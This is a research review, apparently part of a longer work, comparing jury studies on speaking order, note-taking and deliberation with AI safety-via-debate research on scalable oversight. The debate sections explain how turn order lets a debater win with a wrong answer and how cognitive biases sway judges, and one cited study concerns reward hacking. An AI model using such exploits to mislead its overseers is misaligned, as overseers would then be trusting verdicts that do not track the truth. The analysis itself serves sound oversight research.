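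Judges can also bring in the second side earlier by allowing interim statements, in which lawyers briefly explain during the evidence how a witness fits into their case. These statements could help jurors organize testimony that arrives out of order. But, as with the opening statements in Hastie's experiment, an interim statement by one side might give that side's story an advantage. If both lawyers spoke at each point, jurors would have a rival account to compare, which under the story model should make them less confident in the first story. The Scottish review does not cover interim statements, and experiments on opening statements cannot establish whether interim statements work.

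Splitting a trial into stages keeps some evidence from jurors until they need it. For example, a jury may decide whether a company caused an injury before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Sympathy for the plaintiff then can't make weak evidence about the cause look stronger. Devine and colleagues list trial structure among the factors that consistently affect jury decisions, but this doesn't show that jurors keep an open mind for longer. In a split trial, jurors must make a binding decision on the first question sooner and from less evidence. Splitting can also separate evidence that belongs together, as when the severity of an injury helps to show how fast a car was travelling.

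### Written decision aids

A route to verdict is a written list of questions, sometimes a flowchart, that leads jurors step by step to a decision. In a self-defence case, they might first decide whether the defendant believed he was in danger, and then whether his response was reasonable, so they don't have to remember the whole law. The questions make jurors check each legal requirement, which most of Hastie's students did not do on their own.

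Ede and Goodman-Delahunty (2013) gave 183 mock jurors a route to verdict, a written summary of the judge's instructions or neither. The route to verdict improved answers to difficult questions about applying the law but not to simple ones. The written summary improved answers to simple questions but not to difficult ones, which suggests that it helped jurors remember the instructions but not understand them better. Wiener and colleagues (2004) also found that a route to verdict helped in a capital murder case, though rewriting the instructions in plain language helped more.

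Other experiments found no benefit, which the Scottish Government's review attributes partly to weaknesses in their design. In one, by Essex and Goodman-Delahunty, the law was already fairly easy and the judge never mentioned the aid. Jurors may ignore a list of questions if nobody explains how to use it.

Jurors usually get even a good list of questions only after hearing all the evidence, which is too late to keep them from settling on a story during the trial. The list can still make them notice that a convincing story lacks something the law requires. Judges could combine the list with early instruction by handing it out at the start, but these experiments did not test that.

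### Better understanding or later commitment?

The table ranks the procedures by the strength of the evidence that they improve memory or understanding. Little is known about whether they delay jurors' commitment to a story, as the last column shows.

| Procedure | Memory and understanding | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | Better memory in nearly all mock trials | No direct test |
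| Law before and after the evidence | Better understanding in most experiments, mixed results for memory | Later decisions in one experiment, no difference in another |
| Written decision aids | Better application of the law in some experiments | No direct test |
| Discussion during the trial | Many corrected mistakes; expert testimony easier to follow | No difference in jurors' own reports, but more early talk of verdicts |
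| Questions from jurors | No gain when tested together with notes | No direct test |
| Splitting the trial; interim statements | No direct test | No direct test |

Instructing jurors on the law before the evidence ranks first for delaying commitment, although the support for it comes mainly from Smith's experiment. Hearing the defence without delay is a distant second, because Carbone's result may be due to chance. Warnings are easy to give but leave most of the problem in place, and asking jurors to justify themselves or play devil's advocate did not work at all. A judge who wants jurors to wait therefore has most reason to explain the law at the start and again at the end. Letting jurors take notes is also worthwhile because it helps memory, and in ForsterLee and Horowitz's experiment, jurors who had both notes and early instruction did best.

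## Do juries deliberate better when they begin with the evidence or with a vote?

Most jurors already favour a verdict when they retire to deliberate. The jury can begin by finding out which verdict each juror favours, or by going over the evidence together. Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington described both approaches in *Inside the Jury* (1983), a study of 69 mock juries that all watched the same murder trial.

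In verdict-driven deliberation, the jury votes almost immediately and then organizes its discussion around the possible verdicts. Jurors who have declared a position tend to argue for it by citing the testimony that supports it. In evidence-driven deliberation, the jury delays the first vote and tries to work out what happened. Jurors can then mention a fact without saying which verdict it favours, and the jury tries to combine their stories into one before choosing a verdict that fits it. According to Devine and colleagues, 28% of the juries were verdict-driven, 35% were evidence-driven, and the rest mixed the two.

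The film showed the trial of Frank Johnson. A verdict-driven jury might weigh Caldwell's threat that afternoon, which gave Johnson a motive for murder, against the punch Caldwell threw just before the stabbing, which suggests self-defence. An evidence-driven jury would first try to settle whether Caldwell had his razor out.

### One trial, 69 juries

The researchers recruited 828 people from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties. The judge required a unanimous verdict from a third of the juries, at least ten of the twelve votes from another third, and at least eight from the rest (Moss, 1984, *Book Review*). The researchers filmed the deliberations and classified every remark by whether it concerned the facts or the law.

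*Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985) describes a study in which each juror wrote down a verdict, a second choice and how certain they were before deliberating. The juries could then vote however they liked, but even jurors who postponed a group vote had already chosen a verdict in private. Real jurors don't have to do this, so the study may understate the benefit of postponing the vote.

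The stricter the voting rule, the longer the juries deliberated. Those that had to be unanimous also discussed the evidence and the law much more thoroughly. Their results differed too:

| | Unanimity required (23 juries) | Ten or eight votes enough (46 juries) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not reach a verdict | 3 | 1 |
| Convicted of first-degree murder | 0 | 6 |
| Began with at least four jurors for first-degree murder | 5 | 11 |
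| Began that way and convicted of first-degree murder | 0 | 4 |

Legal experts who reviewed the case thought second-degree murder was the correct verdict and first-degree murder could not be justified. All six juries that chose first-degree murder had seriously misunderstood the judge's definitions. If the voting rule made no difference, all six would fall in the larger group by chance about one time in thirteen, so this result is only suggestive evidence that the rule matters.

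In juries that had to be unanimous, a quarter of error corrections came after one faction had reached eight members, when a jury that needed only eight votes could already have stopped. When unanimity was not required, discussions were also more combative and members of small factions spoke less.

These results compare voting rules, which the researchers assigned at random, rather than deliberation styles, which the juries chose. According to the law firm Proskauer, juries that don't have to be unanimous tend to be more verdict-driven, and jurors who must agree unanimously report more satisfaction and confidence. They may do so because everyone had to accept the verdict, whether the jury began with the evidence or a vote.

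### Does the style make the difference?

In *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, Ellsworth (1989) compared the styles more directly. She showed a slightly shorter version of the film to 18 juries in California and analysed their first hour of deliberation. Half voted almost at once. The nine that waited talked more, spent more time on the important issues and brought out more facts, but did not spend more time on the law.

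Voting first had the advantage of making the discussion slightly better organized, because jurors with moderate views could ask those at the extremes to explain themselves. Juries that waited to vote tended to wander from topic to topic at first.

Ellsworth's juries chose when to vote, although the experimenter had told them that most juries begin with a straw vote. A jury whose members expect to agree has little reason to delay a vote and may also have less to discuss. With nine juries of each kind, a few talkative people could account for much of the difference. Ellsworth also could not compare verdicts, because none of her juries reached one within the hour. The unanimous juries in *Inside the Jury* took an average of two hours and 18 minutes.

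The same problem affects research on real juries. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires that the National Center for State Courts had collected from nearly 3,500 jurors in 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Jurors who privately disagreed with their jury's verdict reported earlier first votes. On a scale from 1 (right at the beginning) to 6 (only at the end), the average was 2.5 for dissenters who held out and hung the jury, 2.8 for dissenters who went along with the others, and 3.1 for everyone else. Early votes may harden disagreements, but jurors who already see that they disagree may also vote early to find out how divided they are.

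Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning juries a deliberation style. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kameda (1991) gave mock juries a civil case and told some to begin with each juror's personal judgment and others to consider two legal criteria in turn as a group. Juries that began with personal judgments found the defendant liable more often than the others when the law required both criteria, and less often when either was enough. The procedure affected the verdicts, but the experiment does not show which juries decided better.

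Reardon also assigned the deliberation styles, and their effect on jurors' stories differed between students and other adults. Neither experiment shows that starting with the evidence is generally better.

### Why the first majority usually prevails

In Waters and Hans's survey, as in earlier research, the initial majority usually prevailed. Of the juries with a substantial initial majority for conviction, such as eight of twelve, 89% convicted, and of those with a similar majority for acquittal, 87% acquitted.

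One reason majorities tend to win is that all the jurors have heard the same evidence. If it has persuaded eight of them, it may well persuade the others when they go over it again. A larger faction also has more people to think of arguments. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stasser and colleagues (1984) set up mock juries with two-thirds majorities and had two members of the majority argue for the other side. Jurors' changes of mind followed the number of arguments for each verdict rather than the original split, which suggests that majorities win largely by argument.

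Some jurors give in without being convinced. Waters and Hans report that about one in ten jurors said they would have reached a different verdict from their jury's if they had been a "one-person jury", and 38% of juries had at least one such juror. Of these 351 jurors, 269 went along with the majority. However, the question was ambiguous, and some jurors may have answered with the view they held before the discussion.

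Deliberation can still matter. If a jury talks for three hours before its first vote, that vote already reflects the discussion, so its agreement with the final verdict is weak evidence of what the discussion achieved. Many juries also have no clear majority to follow. In the survey, 80% of juries that were closely split on the first vote still convicted or acquitted.

The majority has less power when there are several possible verdicts. In *Inside the Jury*, over 30% of the juries that had to be unanimous did not return the verdict that their eight-person faction had supported. The style of deliberation can therefore matter most before the first vote, in close cases, and when jurors have more than two verdicts to choose from.

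The way jurors vote can create its own order effect. Davis and colleagues (1988) set up evenly split six-person mock juries. When jurors voted one after another, 75% of the juries acquitted if the supporters of acquittal voted first, compared with 61% if the supporters of conviction did. When everyone voted at once, 69% acquitted. A juror who has just heard three votes for "guilty" may mistake half the jury for a majority. Devine and colleagues think voting order clearly influences individual jurors, but consider its effect on verdicts uncertain.

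### Does discussion correct jurors' mistakes?

Ellsworth's juries were good at correcting factual mistakes. Most mentioned the razor in Caldwell's back pocket early on and then dropped the subject. Later, someone would suggest that Caldwell had put the razor away by reflex after the stabbing, or that a passer-by had put it there. The juries eventually rejected these ideas and concluded that Caldwell had not drawn the razor. After an hour, no jury was still wrong about an important fact. Jurors also did better on a factual test than people who had watched the film but not deliberated.

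Deliberation did not improve the jurors' understanding of the law. They answered an average of 11.7 out of 18 true-or-false questions correctly, about the same as people who had not deliberated. When a jury changed its position on a legal point, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one 48% of the time. On two juries, people who had voted not guilty switched to manslaughter because others persuaded them that self-defence was the same as involuntary manslaughter, which the judge had said was not relevant to the case.

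Ellsworth observed that jurors who were right defended their memory of the facts but not their understanding of the law. Jurors were often unsure of the law, so the most forceful speaker tended to prevail. But correcting mistakes about the facts seldom changed anyone's vote. The jurors disagreed mainly about what the facts showed about Johnson's state of mind, and they could not settle that by checking one another's memories.

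Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested whether discussion helps jurors weigh evidence. They had 192 students, in 32 six-person juries, hear a lawsuit by a man who blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at work. One side's expert relied on a well-designed study of rats, while the other's relied on a study with no control group or peer review. Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts' credentials and fees, and half also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weak study.

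Each juror gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after deliberating, and the researchers combined these into a 22-point accuracy scale. They report that deliberation improved accuracy when the cross-examination had exposed the flaws. When it had not, jurors with a low need for cognition became less accurate, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Deliberation may therefore help jurors share a good argument they have already heard, but not reliably help them come up with one. However, the unadjusted averages rose by about 1.2 points in both groups, so the contrast depends on the researchers' statistical model.

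Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed within half an hour on the verdict that the strong study supported. Juries that made more comments were less likely to do so. Salerno and her colleagues had not predicted this result, and juries that find a case difficult may talk longer. The result is still a reason not to treat the longer discussions of evidence-driven juries as proof of better decisions.

A group can correct its members' errors more easily if they make different ones. Suppose each of twelve jurors independently has a 40% chance of favouring the wrong verdict. A majority will be wrong in 16% of juries, and 18% will be evenly split. If something about the trial raises every juror's chance of error to 60%, a majority will be wrong in 67% of juries. Because the majority usually prevails, deliberation would tend to reduce errors in the first case and increase them in the second.

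Ellsworth also noticed that thorough deliberation depended on disagreement among jurors. Jurors mostly cited testimony that supported their own verdict, which helped the group compare interpretations. But a jury sometimes overlooked a major issue when only one juror, or none, favoured the verdict to which it was relevant.

### Can deliberation reduce order effects?

Jurors in a trial all hear the evidence in the same order, as would a panel of judges who all read the same AI debate. If that order favors one side, it may influence all of them in the same direction, and none of them has heard the case in a different order. Jurors can remind one another of forgotten testimony, but they may find it harder to notice an interpretation they all share.

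No experiment appears to have tested directly whether deliberation reduces the advantage of going first or last. Reardon compared judgments before and after deliberation but did not swap the order of the two sides, and Kerr and Jung studied discussion during the trial. A direct test would swap the order and compare its effect on judgments before and after deliberation.

### Should judges tell juries to postpone the first vote?

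A judge could easily tell jurors to go through the evidence before they vote. Jurors who have not publicly committed to a verdict may find it easier to change their minds, and Ellsworth's results suggest that they would discuss the facts more fully.

Jurors would still have opinions if the vote were postponed. In Waters and Hans's survey, about four in five had begun to lean towards one side before deliberation started. A juror who opens the discussion with "I think he's guilty" has made much the same commitment as one who votes.

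Davis and his colleagues varied the timing of the vote, though only by five minutes. In split juries that voted before any discussion, jurors who favoured acquittal but voted after three people had said "guilty" were five times as likely to switch as jurors whose juries voted simultaneously. Five minutes of discussion removed this effect. But jurors who favoured conviction were also swayed by the votes before theirs, and more so after the discussion.

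Courts can structure deliberation further by having jurors answer questions about the evidence and letting the verdict follow from the answers. Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Decisions?*, tested this with 49 mock juries, which deliberated by video call on whether a man had defamed his former maid. Some juries chose the verdict themselves, while others answered up to four questions and gave reasons for each answer.

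| | Jurors who favoured "not liable" before deliberation | Juries that found him not liable |
|---|---|---|
| Jury chose the verdict | 43% | 41% |
| Jury answered questions with reasons | 48% | 93% |

The questions had a large effect, but it was not clearly an improvement, because Burd and colleagues had written an ambiguous case with no obviously correct verdict. The comparison was also imperfect, since only the juries that chose the verdict themselves had to be unanimous. The other juries may not have realized what their answers implied, and 17 of the 27 answered no to the first question, whether the man had made a defamatory statement. In an earlier experiment without deliberation, similar questions also made individuals less likely to find for the maid, while asking for reasons alongside an ordinary verdict made no reliable difference. The questions themselves may therefore explain most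 of the effect, rather than better discussion.

Judges have some reason to suggest that juries discuss the evidence before voting, but not enough to require it. They could also advise jurors to hold back their preferred verdicts at first and then vote simultaneously on paper, so that earlier votes can't influence later ones. In close cases, twelve-person mock juries deadlocked less often with private votes than with public ones, but six-person juries deadlocked more often.

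A better test would randomly assign juries to vote first or to discuss the evidence first. Researchers could use a case in which they know which side has the stronger evidence, like that of the two cancer experts, and compare how often each group reaches the verdict that the stronger evidence supports.

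## What does the order of turns change in an AI debate?

Mitchell complained that the defence cannot answer the prosecutor's rebuttal. In an AI debate, the designer decides how many statements go unanswered and which side makes them.

### Three rounds in each format

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue for opposing answers over three rounds. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguish two formats by what each debater can read before writing. In simultaneous debate, both can read only the arguments from earlier rounds. In sequential debate, Alice writes first in each round, and Bob can also read her new argument before writing his.

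| Round | Sequential: Alice has read | Sequential: Bob has read | Simultaneous: both have read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Alice's first argument | Nothing |
| 2 | Round 1 | Round 1 and Alice's second argument | Round 1 |
| 3 | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 1 and 2 and Alice's third argument | Rounds 1 and 2 |

In sequential debate, Bob can answer Alice three times, and Alice can answer Bob twice. Alice can't answer Bob's third argument, so he could save his strongest point for it, as prosecutors sometimes do with their rebuttal. In simultaneous debate, each side can answer the other twice. This treats the two sides equally, but it leaves both third arguments unanswered instead of only Bob's.

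The judge of a simultaneous debate still reads one side before the other, so primacy and recency effects remain possible. The designer can counterbalance them by also showing the judge the same transcript with the two sides swapped, which still makes sense because neither argument in a round refers to the other. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had AI judges read its three-round simultaneous debates once in each order. Both versions contain the same words, so a consistent difference in verdicts must come from the reading order.

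Swapping the order of turns doesn't work in a sequential debate, because Bob's replies would come before the arguments they answer. Engel and colleagues had a similar problem when they reordered the evidence in the theft case. The designer has to generate a new debate in which Bob goes first. Its arguments will be different, so it takes many pairs of debates to separate the effect of order from the effect of content. Even then, the comparison combines the second speaker's benefit from being read last with its benefit from replying.

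The order of turns can't be reversed in a debate where one side criticizes the other's solution, because the solution has to come first. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. One version of their debate ended with the critique, and another ended with the solver's reply to it.

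### Why the original proposal has debaters alternate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Their first example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it, so the debate narrows from comparing two destinations to a question about passports, which the judge can check. The debaters never list everything relevant to the choice. If both argue as well as possible, the judge can assume that the loser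 had no better line of argument. A debater who drops the dispute and proposes Hawaii instead should lose.

When the question is about counting, a debate can narrow the disagreement precisely. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes lie below some very large number, and the same method works on a small one. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round, Alice must divide the disputed range in half and say how many primes each half contains, and Bob says which count is wrong.

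| Round | Alice's claim | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 1 prime from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 1 prime from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 14 is not prime, but 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Alice could have put the error elsewhere but could not have avoided it, because two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total. The judge only has to do addition and check one number. A range of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds.

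If Alice and Bob write at the same time, Alice doesn't know in round 2 which half Bob is challenging. If she waits to find out, each halving takes two rounds, so the debate needs eight rounds instead of four. She can reduce this to five by dividing both halves in advance, but then she has to make nearly twice as many divisions. This is practical only because Bob has just two possible challenges. In an argument about a holiday there might be dozens, and Alice could not answer all of them beforehand.

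Three sequential rounds can form a single chain of six statements, each answering the one before, whereas three simultaneous rounds produce two chains of three. Alice objects to Bali because of the passport while Bob objects to Alaska because of the cold, and in the last round each answers the other's objection. The judge then has to compare two disputes, neither as deep as a single chain would have been.

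Irving and colleagues also connect the length of the chain to the difficulty of the questions a debate can settle. With a single statement, a judge can settle questions whose answers have a proof that is quick to check. Adding replies extends the range. With perfect debaters and enough alternating statements, a judge with limited computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real systems do not argue perfectly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the honest debater in the original framework might need an impossibly long computation. They designed new forms of debate in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation.

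Replies can help a judge even in a debate that is too short to narrow anything down. In a model from Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001), each of five facts favours one of two debaters, and a listener wants to side with whoever has the majority. The debaters know all five facts and cannot lie, but the listener has time to hear only two. If each debater reveals one fact at the same time, even the best rule for choosing a winner is wrong in an average of five of the 32 possible combinations of facts. If one debater reveals a fact first and the other then replies with one, the best rule is wrong in only three.

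Under that rule, a debater who opens with the first fact loses only if the opponent replies with the second. An opponent who replies with anything else in effect admits that the second fact also favours the first speaker. The listener gets this benefit only by following a rather arbitrary rule, so the model shows how useful replies could be but doesn't measure how much ordinary judges gain from them.

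### A model in which the last speaker wins

The chance to reply can also give the second speaker an advantage unrelated to being right. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third, which judged what the digit was. In one version, the honest program won 81.5% of the time when it went second and 67.4% when it went first.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned this game into a mathematical model, which they call feature debate. The world consists of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the right answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. A debate has four steps:

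1. The debaters, who know every feature, state their answers at the same time. A random draw decides who argues first.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, for a fixed number of rounds. The judge can check a feature, so lying about one does not pay.
3. The judge starts with correct probabilities for every possible world and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the answer from the revealed features.
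4. Each debater's score is the distance between the judge's estimate and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between the estimate and the debater's own answer.

The debater with the higher answer tries to raise the estimate, and the other tries to lower it. The final estimate is *L* if the debater who wants a low estimate argues second, and *H* if the debater who wants a high one does. *L* is never higher than *H*, because arguing second is never a disadvantage in this model. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers to give are those between *L* and *H*. If both debaters give answers in that range and argue optimally, the one who argues second wins by the distance between the two answers.

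For example, suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. The judge can't see the lamp or the switches, and knows only that each switch independently has a 10% chance of being up. Both switches are in fact up, so the lamp is off. Each debater has one turn and can reveal either a switch or something irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall. The judge's estimate depends only on how many switches the debaters reveal:

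| Switches revealed | Estimated chance that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| Neither | 18% |
| One | 90% |
| Both | 0% |

Suppose Alice answers 80% and Bob answers 30%.

- **Alice argues second.** If Bob reveals a switch, Alice mentions the wall. If Bob mentions the wall, Alice reveals a switch. Either way the estimate is 90%, which is 60 points from Bob's answer and 10 from Alice's, so Alice wins by 50 points.
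- **Bob argues second.** If Alice reveals a switch, Bob reveals the other, and the estimate is 0%. If Alice mentions the wall, so does Bob, and the estimate is 18%. Bob wins by 50 points in both cases.

The winning margin is 50 points, the difference between 80% and 30%, and which debater wins depends only on the order of turns. Against Alice's 80%, the right answer, 0%, would have been a poor choice because a debater giving it would win by 44 points when arguing second but lose by 80 when arguing first.

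Revealing features simultaneously would not solve the problem. Each debater would have to guess what the other was about to reveal, and could do no better than choose at random among the two switches and the wall. Alice would then win two debates out of three, although Bob's answer is closer to the truth. When Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements as a remedy for unfair turns, they warned of a similar problem, that the game might become noisier.

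Giving each debater a second turn would solve the problem. Either debater could then reveal both switches, and the estimate would fall to 0% whatever the opponent did. Kovařík and Carey prove that the same holds for any question in their model, as long as each debater has at least one turn per relevant feature.

### Reversing the order as a test

Kovařík and Carey are not very worried about unfairness to the debaters, because a designer can choose at random who goes first. But a random order doesn't make the judge's estimate more accurate. In the lamp example, the estimate would still be 90% or 18% depending on who goes first.

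One proposal is to use the advantage of arguing second as a test. If reversing the order changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably bad at finding the truth, because the right answer is a single number and cannot be close to both results, *L* and *H*. In the lamp example, *L* and *H* are 72 points apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by 36 points or more, whatever the right answer is. The designer can therefore run the test even on questions to which nobody knows the answer.

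Irving and colleagues propose a related check, which is to ask for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the method isn't working. However, the experiments on response mode suggest that asking these questions can affect the final judgment. Reversing the order requires only a final judgment from each debate.

A debate can pass the reversal test and still give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a lamp is on only when ten switches are all up, each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and all ten are up. Each debater gets one turn. The debater arguing that the lamp is on can reveal only one switch, which raises the judge's estimate to just 0.2%. The other debater mentions the wall, which is irrelevant. The judge's final estimate is 0.2% whoever goes first, even though the lamp is on.

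The order of turns also makes no difference in the model when the features are independent pieces of evidence, like the fibres and the search in the robbery case. Each debater reveals the strongest items for its own side. The judge can still reach the wrong answer if one side has many weaker items and too few turns to present them.

### The model's ideal judge

In this model, the second speaker has an advantage only because they choose what to reveal after seeing the opponent's choice, when the opponent can no longer respond. This is not a recency effect, because the judge reaches the same estimate from the same features in any order.

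A real judge may also be influenced by the order itself. Kovařík and Carey note that the first speaker might benefit from anchoring or from framing the issue. That could cancel out the second speaker's advantage, so that reversing the order changes little even in a debate that tracks the truth poorly. A judge who gives too much weight to whatever comes last would make the change larger. Two opposite verdicts on the same question can't both be right, so a large change is a warning whatever its cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. More rounds might help if the second speaker is exploiting the lack of a reply, but not if the change comes from the judge's recency bias.

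In the model, style also has no effect on the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Rewriting one side's arguments, for example to include jargon or logical fallacies, shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less.

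However, a person might do better in one respect than the model's judge, who considers the revealed features but not the debaters' reasons for choosing them. A person judging the lamp debate might wonder why a debater who could have revealed the second switch talked about the wall instead.

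## What have experiments found about speaking order in AI debate?

The ideal judge in Kovařík and Carey's model is unaffected by reading order, but real judges can be swayed by it. Most judges in early experiments were AI models, and many favoured an answer because of where it appeared. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that their model judges systematically preferred either the first or the second answer. They recommended having the judge decide each question twice, with the sides swapped, although this doubles the amount of judging.

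Kenton and colleagues tested whether it helps to judge each debate in both speaking orders. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine sets, including reading comprehension, mathematics and science. Four models of varying ability acted as judges. The judges often favoured one position, and did so more in debates than when they answered a question directly or questioned a single adviser. But using both orders made no significant difference to their average accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance.

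The two groups' advice differs partly because they arranged the answers differently. When Khan and colleagues used a single order, they always put the correct answer first. A judge that favoured the first answer would then seem more accurate than it was, and swapping the sides would correct the average. Kenton and colleagues chose at random which answer came first, so a judge's preference for one position helped the correct side about as often as it hurt it. Adding the second order therefore only removed some of the random variation from the average. They concluded that randomizing the positions is enough. This is true for measuring a judge's average accuracy, but the verdict in any single debate may still depend on which side came first.

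### Speaking in turn or at the same time

Kenton and colleagues also compared sequential with simultaneous debate. They thought the second speaker might gain from answering the first speaker's final argument, but they found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between the two formats.

Average accuracy can hide a large advantage for the second speaker. Suppose a judge of sequential debates is right 80% of the time when the second speaker has the correct answer, but only 60% of the time when the first speaker has it. If each speaker has the correct answer equally often, the judge is right 70% of the time overall, and the second speaker wins 60% of the debates. A judge of simultaneous debates who is right 70% of the time, whichever speaker has the correct answer, has the same average accuracy but gives neither speaker an advantage.

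The judges may also have made little use of replies, which would help explain why the order of replies did not affect their accuracy. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one, which leaves no room for replies in a simultaneous debate, made no significant difference to accuracy either. Models trained to win debates might make better use of the later rounds, but these models had no such training.

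### Did the second speaker have the easier side?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured which speaker won debates on 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass the exam. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another in all six pairings, with three turns each. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

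Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, two on each question, and swapped speaking order between the two. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates, and more than about 162 wins would be hard to attribute to chance. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would predict. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates.

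However, before each sequential debate, one model chose which answer to defend, and the other had to defend the remaining one. According to the instructions in the appendix, the model that chose its side always opened the debate.

The researchers had also given the opening model a misleading description of the judge, written to conflict with what the model tended to believe. For example, they told a model that put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched sides to suit such a judge, but rarely did so when they had no description. The actual judge had no such personality and was instructed to be analytical and objective.

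An opening speaker might therefore defend revenge before a judge with no particular liking for it, leaving the second speaker the answer the opener would normally have preferred. That could give the second speaker an easier side. On average, 86% of the judge's verdicts on a question went to the same answer, even though the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues also found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, so the second speaker would have had this advantage too if it shared the opener's original view.

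Letting each model open one debate gives the models equal turns at speaking first, but doesn't always do the same for the answers. If the models choose opposite answers, each answer comes first once and second once, so the comparison is fair. If both choose the same answer, that answer comes first in both debates. The descriptions of the judge probably made this more common, because they could push both models towards the same answer.

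Carro and colleagues could check this with their existing data by counting the second speaker's wins only on questions where the two models chose opposite answers. If the second speaker still won more often, the choice of sides could not explain the advantage. Without this check, their result is weak evidence that a judge favours whoever speaks second.

They also compared how persuasive each model was in sequential and simultaneous debates. In both formats, o3 was well ahead, followed by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o did somewhat better in simultaneous debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash in sequential ones, so they swapped the bottom two places between formats. The format may therefore suit some debaters more than others, even when each opens equally often.

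### People judging four detective stories

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people seemed to favour the first speaker. Each of the 369 participants read one debate between sides that accused different suspects. Each debate had three stages: an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The same side went first in every stage. Participants had to open the speeches in order, but could reread earlier ones before deciding.

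Readers identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Guessing between the two suspects would have been right 50% of the time. Among the 72 who read a debate in which neither side's arguments had been rewritten, the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%.

Liu and colleagues state in their appendix that they balanced the speaking order so that they could estimate its effect without confounding. But they balanced it across only four stories, and each story had a fixed order. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in the debates about a missing quarterback and a stolen necklace, while the side accusing an innocent suspect always spoke first in those about a missing briefcase and a school trophy. If the quarterback and necklace mysteries were easier to solve, participants would have done better on them whoever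 spoke first.

The table gives the results for each story. The figures for people cover only the 242 whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column shows the results for six AI models that judged the unaltered debates.

| Story | Side accusing the culprit spoke | People who were right | AI models that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
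| Stolen necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| School trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

People's accuracy differed by 22 points between the trophy and briefcase stories, which had the same speaking order. That difference is as large as the one Liu and colleagues attribute to order. If order had no effect and the researchers had assigned it to the stories at random, there would have been a one-in-six chance that the culprit's side spoke first in both of the easiest stories. More participants would not solve this problem, because the experiment would still have only four stories.

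The participants' explanations suggest one way the stories differed. The necklace thief wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet. Of the participants who relied mainly on physical evidence in that story, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the others. Participants who judged the briefcase and trophy stories hardly ever relied on physical evidence.

The AI models' verdicts are some evidence that the stories don't explain the whole gap. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, so they leaned slightly towards the second speaker. If the first speaker had simply had the stronger case in all four stories, the models would probably have favoured it too. But there were only 24 verdicts, about four debates, and models may find different clues convincing.

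Liu and colleagues also report that participants chose the side with the rewritten arguments 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This difference mostly reflects participants' overall preference for the first speaker, whom they chose in about 61% of the debates, so it adds little separate evidence. That preference may be due to the speaking order or to the stories.

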